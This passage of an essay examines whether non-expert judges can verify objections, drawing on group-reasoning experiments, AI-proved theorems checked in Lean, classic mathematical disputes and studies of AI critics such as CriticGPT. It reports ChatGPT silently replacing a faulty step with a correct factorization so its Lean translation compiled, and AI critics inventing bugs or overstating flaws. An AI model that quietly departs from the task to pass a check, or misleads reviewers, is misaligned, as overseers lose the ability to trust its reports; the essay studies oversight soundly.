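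Another experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it's impossible to know, but the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one. Trouche and colleagues then altered the question so that the same argument became invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind, so the argument's wording can't explain its success.

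Discussion worked better than a printed page. Students first tried the puzzle alone, then in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of them, one student convinced others who had all agreed on a wrong answer. In four, the most confident member was not among those who were right.

The researchers left out another group, which rejected the correct answer even though a member had found it. The group argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since widowers, for example, might fit neither. It understood the logic but lacked an agreed system of words, which Laughlin's first condition requires.

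The reasons for an answer seem to matter more than the answer itself. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. This suggests that a critic who only says "this is wrong" is much less useful than one who shows why.

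These results come from unusually favourable problems, which Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose because arguments were most likely to decide the outcome. They also report an earlier study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. So people sometimes defer to confidence even when they could check the answer.

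Harder problems also weaken the effect. *The more the merrier?* explains that when a solution is hard to demonstrate, group members who can't solve the problem themselves may not recognize the solution when someone offers it, and the group may not adopt it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found only a modest benefit from discussion when people judged whether conclusions followed from pairs of premises.

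*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) had people work out hidden rules from examples, either alone or in groups of four. The groups did only as well as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, but as well as the best individual at avoiding rules that didn't fit the evidence. This suggests that it may be easier to show a group that an idea is wrong than that it is right, perhaps because a single example can refute a rule but can't prove one.

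### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld apply the idea of demonstrability to people who make decisions with AI advice. They argue that an explanation improves these decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

One of their examples is a maze. If an AI only says that there is a route to the exit, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. But many AI explanations just list what influenced the system. For example, highlighting phrases in a film review shows readers why the AI called the review positive, but not whether the review is positive.

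Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Better together | Not better together | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence also did better than either people or the AI alone, so the explanation may have added nothing.

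The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The classification isn't always obvious, either. Two of the studies had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written reasons. The table lists the interactive version as allowing verification, but not the other.

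The confirmation rate also doesn't measure whether a person and an AI do better together than alone. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time and two people who can always tell whether it is right. With its help, the person who is right 80 percent of the time alone improves to only 82 percent, and the one who is right 50 percent of the time improves to 55. The gains are small because, after rejecting a wrong answer, they still have to find the right one.

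Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing a serious error, much as a critic does. For example, a doctor should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely improves decisions, partly because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, so a doctor who confirms that the highlighted spot is irrelevant and rejects the diagnosis may be rejecting a correct one. That would be a failure of materiality, because the flaw is real but doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

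### Can the critique teach what the judge is missing?

If the official doesn't know the rule about clustering, the critic could try to teach it to her. Trouche and colleagues' group experiment gives some reason to think this could work. Before the discussion, 22 percent of the students solved the puzzle alone. Afterwards, 39 percent solved two new puzzles alone. One of these had a different answer, so students couldn't solve both by repeating "yes".

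Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that worked alone throughout. The groups that reached the right answer had 55 members in total, but only 34 students in the whole experiment solved both new puzzles. At least 21 students therefore went along with a right answer but could not repeat the reasoning on both new puzzles. The original puzzle takes only two sentences to explain, and a course in statistics would presumably be harder to learn.

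Teaching takes time, which reduces the benefit of having a critic. Suppose the official needs an hour to learn a rule and five minutes to check each objection that uses it. One objection takes her 65 minutes. Ten objections that use the same rule take 110 minutes, or 11 each, but ten that each need a different rule take almost eleven hours. Teaching therefore makes most sense for judges who see the same kinds of flaw repeatedly. A conversation where she can ask questions might suit her better than a written lesson, but Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort, and can reinforce people's biases.

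How much the official has to trust the critic is harder to measure. Suppose the critic teaches her a false rule, that a comparison of averages requires at least 2,000 pupils. She can understand the rule, carefully check that the analysis has only 1,000, and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the critic supplied the rule along with the objection. She may even be more confident than if she had taken the critic's word for it, since she did the checking herself.

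The judge can protect herself by getting the rule from an outside source, such as a textbook or a statistician who hasn't seen the dispute. An opposing speaker can help by accepting or challenging the rule, but not if both speakers share the same misconception. She can also use the random labels, which let her see the analysis go wrong before she has learned any rule.

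## What happens when only experts can follow the objection?

The city official could have asked a statistician about clustering, but in research mathematics only a few dozen people may be able to settle a dispute, and some of them are usually involved in it. Mathematics is still a good field for testing objections, because its rules of inference are explicit and mathematicians state their claims exactly. In the newest disputes, AI systems wrote the proofs and a proof-checking program had already accepted a version of them.

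### What a proof checker settles

Lean, the program that checked Alpöge's Riemann proof, is also the programming language authors use to write such proofs. Its core, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the proof "compiles". An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept the step without proof, so anyone inspecting a formal proof looks for that word and for added axioms.

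Lean almost never accepts an invalid step, and it checks every line equally strictly. But it checks only the theorem as written in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes that formal statement from the theorem in the published paper and from the advertised achievement, and Lean can't show that the three match.

For example, subtracting one whole number from another can give a negative result, as in 3 − 5 = −2. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, and its designers defined 3 − 5 as 0. Someone who uses those numbers to state that subtraction never gives a negative result gets a theorem that Lean correctly accepts. Lean can't check whether the definitions match what the author meant, so a person has to read them and decide.

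A written proof can also be wrong even though its Lean version is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof to translate into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof wrongly claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1, while the claimed factorization equals −1. ChatGPT returned Lean code that compiled because it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead.

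The usual method of translating a written proof into Lean encourages departures from the written argument. An AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues add that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because someone would then have to check that translation too.

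Lean also can't check whether an argument is new. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, all with Lean versions. One was about how tightly balls can be packed, and Scientific American reports that its proof presented an argument from a 2016 paper as new.

### Navier–Stokes: four derivatives or five

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The equations describe how fluids flow, and according to OpenAI's proof they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI says its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that the Lean version took another 17.

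Few people can read the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), says it "is not written for humans". Mathematicians still believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The certification is a good reason to believe the theorem, provided the formal statement matches it, but a much weaker reason to believe every argument in the paper.

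In October, Bastounis and colleagues reported that the paper and the Lean code prove different intermediate results. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation and its derivatives up to some order *m*. (Derivatives measure how fast a quantity changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on.) The paper claims that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation is enough. The Lean version proves a weaker result because it needs *m* + 5.

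The paper has "Four more derivatives" where the Lean theorem has "w.length + 5". An outsider can confirm this difference without knowing what the lemma is for, but it is harder to decide whether the paper is wrong.

The paper's argument depends on whether an infinite sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid is finite. Four extra derivatives make the terms shrink like 1/r⁴, where *r* is the distance from the centre. Solving the equation loses one power of *r*, so the terms shrink like 1/r³ instead. The number of grid points at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The sum of these contributions is finite, so four derivatives are enough if the paper is right that only one power is lost. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that needs a fifth derivative. On this reading, the lemma in the paper is correct, but Lean hasn't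 checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues object that people can't use the Lean code to vouch for the written proof. They don't claim that the proof itself is wrong. Their objection is sound, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. It would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative lemma in other work, believing that Lean had verified it.

Most outsiders can't follow the other main difference, which is in a bound on a pressure term. The paper uses this bound to show that two solutions must be the same. Its version depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and is proved differently. The two bounds are hard to compare even for specialists, and Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as "delicate and highly time consuming".

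They also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. This shows how quickly a critic can now write an objection that takes people much longer to check. It doesn't show that the model would have found the discrepancies by itself, because they had already named the passage and said what they suspected when they asked.

### The Connes conjecture: Lean on both sides

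One of OpenAI's ten results disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an algebra, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group. This can lose information, so that different groups end up with the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens to groups that meet two technical conditions, ICC and property (T). To disprove this, OpenAI needed two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

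Part of OpenAI's argument is easy to follow. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that one of the groups contains a move that returns to the start after exactly four repetitions, like a quarter turn. The other group has no such move, so the two groups are different. Only a specialist can check that both groups meet the conditions and have the same algebra.

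J. L. Nielsen wrote a paper claiming that the disproof is invalid and the conjecture remains open. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the abstract on 13 September. In it, Nielsen also claims to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, found "two independent paths to failure", and formalized both obstructions in Lean without using "sorry".

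Both sides therefore rely on the same proof checker, Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the metadata for OpenAI's code list no uses of "sorry" in the main formal results. If both sets of code compile without skipped steps or added axioms, they can't contradict each other unless Lean is inconsistent. In that case, Nielsen's formal results can't show that OpenAI's formal theorem is false. At most, they could show that the theorem doesn't mean what OpenAI says it means, and they could be about something other than OpenAI's construction. An outsider can run both sets of code, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether the definitions are right.

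The claim that the conjecture remains open is easier to assess, because OpenAI's isn't the only counterexample. Zhou had a preliminary proof for a different pair of groups by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. If it is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's construction fails. Zhou found it mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and both constructions use the same general mechanism, so they could share a mistake. But Zhou checked the argument personally and checked selected parts in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a formalization of it that takes some results as given. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, claims another counterexample.

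These papers don't show that OpenAI's own construction works. Sienicki and Sienicki's own review project produced 18 assessments of the ten results. They examined these assessments and found no confirmed error in any main result. Only one assessment covered the Connes chapter, and it judged the construction sound. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists OpenAI's counterexample, but a listing there doesn't show how closely anyone checked the proof.

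Nielsen is therefore very probably wrong that the conjecture remains open, and probably wrong about OpenAI's construction, though the evidence for that is weaker. An outsider has to take most of this evidence on trust. OpenAI's confidence is no reason to trust it either. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the company had to reassess an earlier proof attempt after experts criticized it.

### Judging the objector instead of the objection

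People who can't check an objection tend to look at who is making it. Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, describes this happening to Jennifer Nielsen, apparently the woman in the title. On the day in November 2026 when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, she claimed it had a potentially fatal flaw. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, said they had full confidence in the proof. Nielsen kept objecting that the code didn't prove the hypothesis, and social media accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated her claims.

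The critic had described herself as a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, but the university told Singal that she was no longer an active one. This is a reason to trust her less, but it doesn't affect what the code proves. Critics without credentials are sometimes right, and another of her papers, about someone else's attempted Riemann proof, seems to Singal to make a legitimate point.

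Outsiders can judge a proof better if specialists agree on the formal statement before anyone claims to have proved it. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is only a few lines long. If a proof ends in exactly that statement and compiles without added axioms, it doesn't matter that nobody can read the 17 million lines before it. An outsider still has to trust the mathematicians who approved the definition, but many more people can check a few lines than can check the whole proof.

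An objection to another of OpenAI's ten results was much easier to settle. A reviewer thought that a formula in a proof about quantum games used the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. In the paper, a bar over a letter marks failure, but the reviewer was reading text extracted from the PDF, and the extraction software had dropped the bar. The objection was right about the altered formula, which had a counterexample, but OpenAI hadn't written that formula. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after inspecting the typeset paper. Anyone could have confirmed that the bar was there without knowing what the formula was for.

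### Kapranov and Voevodsky: fifteen years to accept a counterexample

Experts can also fail to recognize a sound objection, even to their own work. Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or squeezed without being torn. They claimed that structures called strict ∞-groupoids could record all of these properties for any shape. "Strict" means that the rules for combining paths within a shape hold as exact equations.

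In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, which argued that no such structure could record the surface of an ordinary ball. If Simpson was right, the theorem was false. Roughly, the exact equations make two layers of information about the surface independent, but those layers are actually linked.

Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, wrote in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He wrote that he remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

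He gave two reasons why it took so long. Simpson hadn't shown where the mistake in the original paper was, so it wasn't clear which of the two papers was wrong. Mathematicians also rely on one another's reputations, and by 1998 both of the original authors had strong ones. Other researchers had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but nobody challenged them on it.

Simpson's counterexample is harder to confirm than the one to the Jacobian conjecture, because confirming it requires following a proof that no strict ∞-groupoid represents a certain familiar shape. Voevodsky had more than enough skill to do that, but he also had a published theorem to defend and an earlier argument that had satisfied him. If Simpson had named the faulty step, Voevodsky would at least have had a particular line to check again.

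Outsiders could not check either paper. Their best evidence was that specialists had stopped using the theorem, and in this case the specialists' doubts were justified.

### The abc conjecture: an exact location and no agreement

The critics in the dispute over the abc conjecture said where the mistake was but could not offer a counterexample, whereas Simpson had a counterexample but had not located the mistake.

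The conjecture is that when positive whole numbers with no common factor satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, and their product is 6, which is less than 9. More exactly, for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many of these sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that power.

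In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. In a report of about ten pages, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they said that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where other readers had already got stuck.

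Mochizuki's proof uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and measures them on different scales. Scholze and Stix argued that the crucial inequality becomes empty once all the scales are related consistently. This is roughly like finding a surprising gap between a price in yen and a price in dollars, then seeing the gap disappear when both are converted into the same currency.

Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and oversimplified it by treating separate copies as the same object, when the proof depends on keeping them apart. To decide who is right, a reader has to know which copies the theory allows mathematicians to treat as the same, so even a reader who knows which corollary is disputed still has to understand the theory.

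In 2021 a journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed the papers. He was its chief editor but, according to the institute, took no part in the decision. Publication didn't persuade the critics, and number theorists outside his circle generally still regard the conjecture as unproved.

A counterexample to the conjecture would settle the dispute, but there may well be none, even if the proof is wrong. Scholze and Stix only claim that one step doesn't follow. Mochizuki's side could show that it does by proving Corollary 3.12 in Lean, provided the critics agreed that the formal statement was the right one. The lack of a formal proof is weaker evidence against him, since even a correct theory of this length would take a lot of work to formalize. That excuse may become less convincing if AI systems can formalize a 166-page paper in 17 hours.

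### What outsiders could check

| Objection | What an outsider can check | What takes an expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quantum formula is backwards | Whether the printed formula has a bar | Nothing more, once the bar is there | Withdrawn |
| The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version differ | That one needs four extra derivatives and the other five | Whether the paper's argument is correct | The difference is real, but no error in the paper has been shown |
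| OpenAI's disproof of the Connes conjecture fails | Whether each side's Lean code compiles | Whether the definitions match the claims | Other counterexamples contradict the claim that the conjecture is open |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem is false | Only how specialists behave | The whole counterexample | Voevodsky accepted it after 15 years |
| Mochizuki's proof of abc has a gap | Only how specialists behave | Whether the copies can be identified | Disputed |

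Outsiders could check an objection when it came down to something that both sides would read in the same way, such as a printed bar or the number 5. That is what makes a statement exoteric in Goldman's sense. The length of the proof doesn't explain which objections outsiders could check. An outsider can compare two numbers from a 166-page paper and a large body of code, but can't assess a ten-page report on one corollary. Giving an exact location isn't enough if the two sides read it differently. In the abc dispute, they disagree about what counts as the same object, so a more exact reference to the disputed line wouldn't settle the dispute.

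Precise details can also make testimony look like evidence. When a critic reports tracing 37,000 lines of code, the number describes how much work went into the objection, but it doesn't help someone who can't read the code tell whether the flaw is real. An AI critic can easily supply line numbers, technical terms and code that compiles, so a judge shouldn't treat them as signs that the critic is right.

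Famous disputes are a selected sample, and they probably make pointing out a flaw look less useful than it is. A mathematician who finds a mistake usually emails the author, who corrects or withdraws the paper, and few people hear of it. Disputes become famous when the theorem or the people involved are famous, or when the two sides can't agree. These cases therefore can't show how often experts confirm sound objections or accept unsound ones.

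The sample also leaves out every mistake that nobody has pointed out. Voevodsky gives an example from another of his papers, which several groups of mathematicians studied and used from 1993 onwards without noticing that a key lemma was wrong. He discovered the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures in which the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all its applications.

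## Do people find more real flaws when an AI points them out?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first well-known experiment comparing how many flaws people find in the same answers with and without an AI's critiques. People found more flaws with the critiques, and a later study of computer code had the same result. But most of the people in these studies lacked time or care more than skill, so the results are weaker evidence about judges who couldn't have found the flaws alone.

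### Summaries with planted flaws

The judges were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a short story or news article of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, and listed as many flaws as possible. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90 percent of the time.

Contractors who got help also saw up to eight critiques written by an AI model and could copy them into their own lists with one click. They changed the wording of only 15 percent of the critiques they copied. Each critique came with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was, so a contractor could have picked the ones with high scores without checking them.

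Contractors found at least one flaw in 54 percent of the model-written summaries without help and in 78 percent with help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These results don't show that the extra flaws were real, because a contractor who believed every critique would also have listed more flaws and given lower ratings, and nobody had an independent list of the flaws in these summaries.

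Saunders and colleagues therefore needed summaries with known flaws. They asked contractors to write misleading summaries and describe the flaw in each one, which had to be serious and take readers a long time to notice. The contractor who wrote each summary later checked whether other contractors had found the planted flaw and judged whether each critique they wrote was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
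|---|---|---|
| Contractors who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The increase from 27 to 45 percent is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant by the rule of thumb in the tutoring example. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that contractors weren't just copying whatever the model wrote. But they listed more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary based on the figures in the table.

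The model didn't always name the planted flaw, perhaps partly because it could sometimes recognize a bad summary without being able to say what was wrong. The 45 percent therefore doesn't measure how often contractors accepted the flaw when the model named it. Suppose they found it 27 percent of the time when the model didn't name it. If the model named it in half the summaries, contractors must have accepted it 63 percent of the time in those summaries. If the model named it in only a quarter, they must have accepted it almost every time. The results fit either case, so they don't show how easy the named flaws were to check.

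Many of the extra flaws were also unimportant. The largest increase was in critiques that contractors called minor, though major and critical ones increased too. Saunders and colleagues admit that some of the critiques people found with help were nit-picky. Finding more small flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing verdicts. Saunders and colleagues asked contractors which answer was better and compared their choices with those of five people working without help. Human-written critiques made the contractors' choices significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques made them faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that good critiques can improve verdicts and that the model's weren't yet good enough. However, the test was a little unfair to critics, because a judge who saw a real flaw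 that all five people had missed would have been counted as wrong.

The contractors weren't weaker than the critic. Saunders and colleagues say the task wasn't very hard for people, and they had trained the model on critiques from the same pool of contractors. People's critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's. The model's help was closer to that of a second reader. In an early version of the experiment, contractors spent just over six minutes on a summary whether or not they had help, but found 0.74 flaws without it and 1.31 with eight critiques. They could have spent longer, so they were probably limited more by patience than by time.

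### Bugs in computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing code. Their judges were contractors from the pool that rated answers for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a piece of code, and they could run it and look things up in manuals. The critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

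The study used two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted some into code that ChatGPT had written, checking that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The others were natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier reviewer had noticed. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to catch.

In one illustration, a function is supposed to return several separate empty lists. A contractor changes it so that it returns the same list several times. The output looks right until someone adds an item to one list and the item appears in all of them. Many readers would overlook the change, but anyone who can run Python can confirm the bug once a critic explains it.

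Contractors reviewed code either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About as many as CriticGPT |
| Invented bugs reported | Fewest | Most | In between |

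McAleese and colleagues present these rates as charts, but they give figures for how often raters preferred each kind of review. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's reviews to human reviews more than 80 percent of the time. On code with natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews 63 percent of the time, and reviews by people using CriticGPT to reviews by people working alone 60 percent of the time.

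The contractors therefore added little to the number of bugs that CriticGPT caught. They mainly helped by removing some of its mistakes. They often deleted its comments, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But their reviews also contained more invented bugs than those of people working alone, so they must have accepted some false claims that they wouldn't have made themselves, even though they could run the code.

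Some of CriticGPT's objections were true but unimportant. In one review, it found a real flaw in a program that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT objected that someone could give another folder a similar name. This is easy to confirm, because a file in "/safedir-old" would pass the check. CriticGPT also complained that the program could read files but not write to them, although the task hadn't asked for that. McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious its other objections were.

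The counts of invented bugs are less reliable than the counts of bugs caught. Raters could check whether a review caught a known bug by comparing it with a written description. They had no such description when judging whether a review had invented a bug, and they agreed with each other much less about this. McAleese and colleagues say that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. A convincing false claim could therefore have fooled both the reviewer and the rater and gone uncounted.

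Unlike the people who read summaries, these reviewers sometimes lacked relevant knowledge. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why people caught fewer bugs than the models. The most important is that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by their not knowing enough about, for example, a particular Python library, and then by some bugs being very hard to spot. The paper doesn't break down its results by reason, so we can't tell how well people confirmed bugs in libraries they didn't know. A reviewer could look up an unfamiliar rule in a manual, just as the city official could consult a statistics textbook.

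### Flawless answers and contest problems

OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem in an answer, another contractor read both the answer and the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

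The fourfold difference may not be due only to the critiques, because the two groups of answers weren't the same. The 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had objected to. If the critic tended to pick out the worst answers, people would have marked down more of them even without reading what it wrote. Also, no one knew in advance which problems were real.

In another experiment, where the right answer was known, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. One solution in each pair passed a set of tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the one that passed, and they couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference.

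These contractors were perhaps the weakest judges in any of OpenAI's experiments, relative to the work they had to judge. But the result doesn't show that they couldn't confirm a sound critique, because the critic usually missed the bugs. The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4. A current model would probably find more bugs, and researchers could then test whether the contractors can follow the explanation. They should also try letting contractors run the code, because a critic could then give them an input that makes the wrong solution fail.

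### Errors in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. They checked 316 of its objections, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. The papers had already been through peer review, so earlier reviewers had presumably missed most of these mistakes or thought them too small to mention. That suggests the AI helped, but the study didn't test how many mistakes the experts who checked the objections would have found without it.

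The objections included both sound and unsound ones, so the 83 percent isn't a confirmation rate. If the experts judged every objection correctly, 83 percent of the objections were sound. But an expert who accepted five of every six objections at random would have produced the same figure. The experts had also built the checker, which is another reason to want an independent test.

Expert knowledge mattered much more for some objections than for others. One objection was that a paper gave the number of optimization steps as 500 on one page and 1,000 on another. Anyone could confirm the mismatch, and both the expert and the AI considered it minor.

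An objection to a paper on optimal control was much harder to check. The paper compared two ways of choosing an action, one that always picks one exact action and one that picks at random from a continuous range. Its proof divided the first method's probability density by the second's, but the first method has no density in the required sense, so the ratio doesn't exist. The expert concluded that this invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. A judge without training in probability could confirm the two numbers of steps and still be unable to assess this flaw.

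In another case, a paper claimed that its method never gives two different networks the same representation. The AI objected that a step in the proof didn't follow, which left open whether the theorem was true. The expert confirmed the objection, then disproved the theorem by constructing two different networks, one labelled with the numbers 0 and 2 and the other with 1 and 3, and showing that the method could give them the same representation. If the AI had supplied this counterexample, a less skilled judge could have checked it with a few substitutions.

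Even the experts had trouble judging which mistakes mattered. They classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, meaning that these could change a result, affect its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The AI classed 76 as substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. Bianchi and colleagues say that the experts sometimes disagreed with each other too.

Many of the false alarms were easy to dismiss. In one case, text-extraction software had dropped a square root sign, much as it dropped the bar in OpenAI's quantum formula. The checker also missed 40 percent of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of their own papers.

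### Peer reviewers and programmers at work

People are less likely to check every objection when they have other work to do. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested AI feedback on peer reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference. They randomly chose about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive feedback. The AI commented on the reviews, not on the papers, and mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific.

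Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 percent updated their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. When two researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, they preferred the updated version 89 percent of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the comparison doesn't measure how good the typical suggestion was.

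Reviewers adopted about 18 percent of all the comments, by an AI model's count. A busy reviewer might agree with a comment and still ignore it, so this isn't a confirmation rate either. Papers whose reviewers were chosen to receive feedback were slightly more likely to be accepted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The AI's comments that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper were the most like a critique of an answer. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The AI pointed to a table that seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The reviewer could check the comment with a glance at the table. Such comments were rare, because the AI had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. The reviewers were researchers judging work in their own field, and most were probably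 short of time rather than less knowledgeable than the AI.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at the AI conference ICML to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models, and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. This trial can measure the effect of allowing more AI use, but it can't isolate the effect of pointing out a flaw, because reviewers can use a language model for many other things.

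At OpenAI, an AI code reviewer raises objections to programmers' code. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers change their code in response to 53 percent of its comments, and that over 80 percent of users' reactions to comments are positive. They have also seen fewer cases of approved code needing a bug fix. There was no control group, though, and a programmer might change working code just to satisfy the reviewer. Programmers also often use AI to make the changes, so a change doesn't show that a person understood the objection.

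Most programmers know their own code well, so they aren't typical weak judges unless an AI wrote the code entirely. People acted on 46 percent of comments on such AI-written code, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people. They may have found comments on unfamiliar code harder to assess, or the comments may have been worse.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms. They estimate the value of showing a comment like this:

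value = (chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 80 percent of an AI's comments are right, and that, before counting the time spent checking, a correct comment saves an hour of work and a false alarm wastes 15 minutes. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average comment saves 35 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average comment wastes 5 minutes. An accurate critic can therefore be worse than no critic if its objections take too long to check.

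### What this means for judges who lack expertise

The best evidence that critics help people with gaps in their knowledge comes from CriticGPT's reviewers, who caught more bugs with its help even though some didn't know the relevant library. But they were experienced programmers who could run the code, so they were much better equipped to check a criticism than a city official judging a statistical analysis would be.

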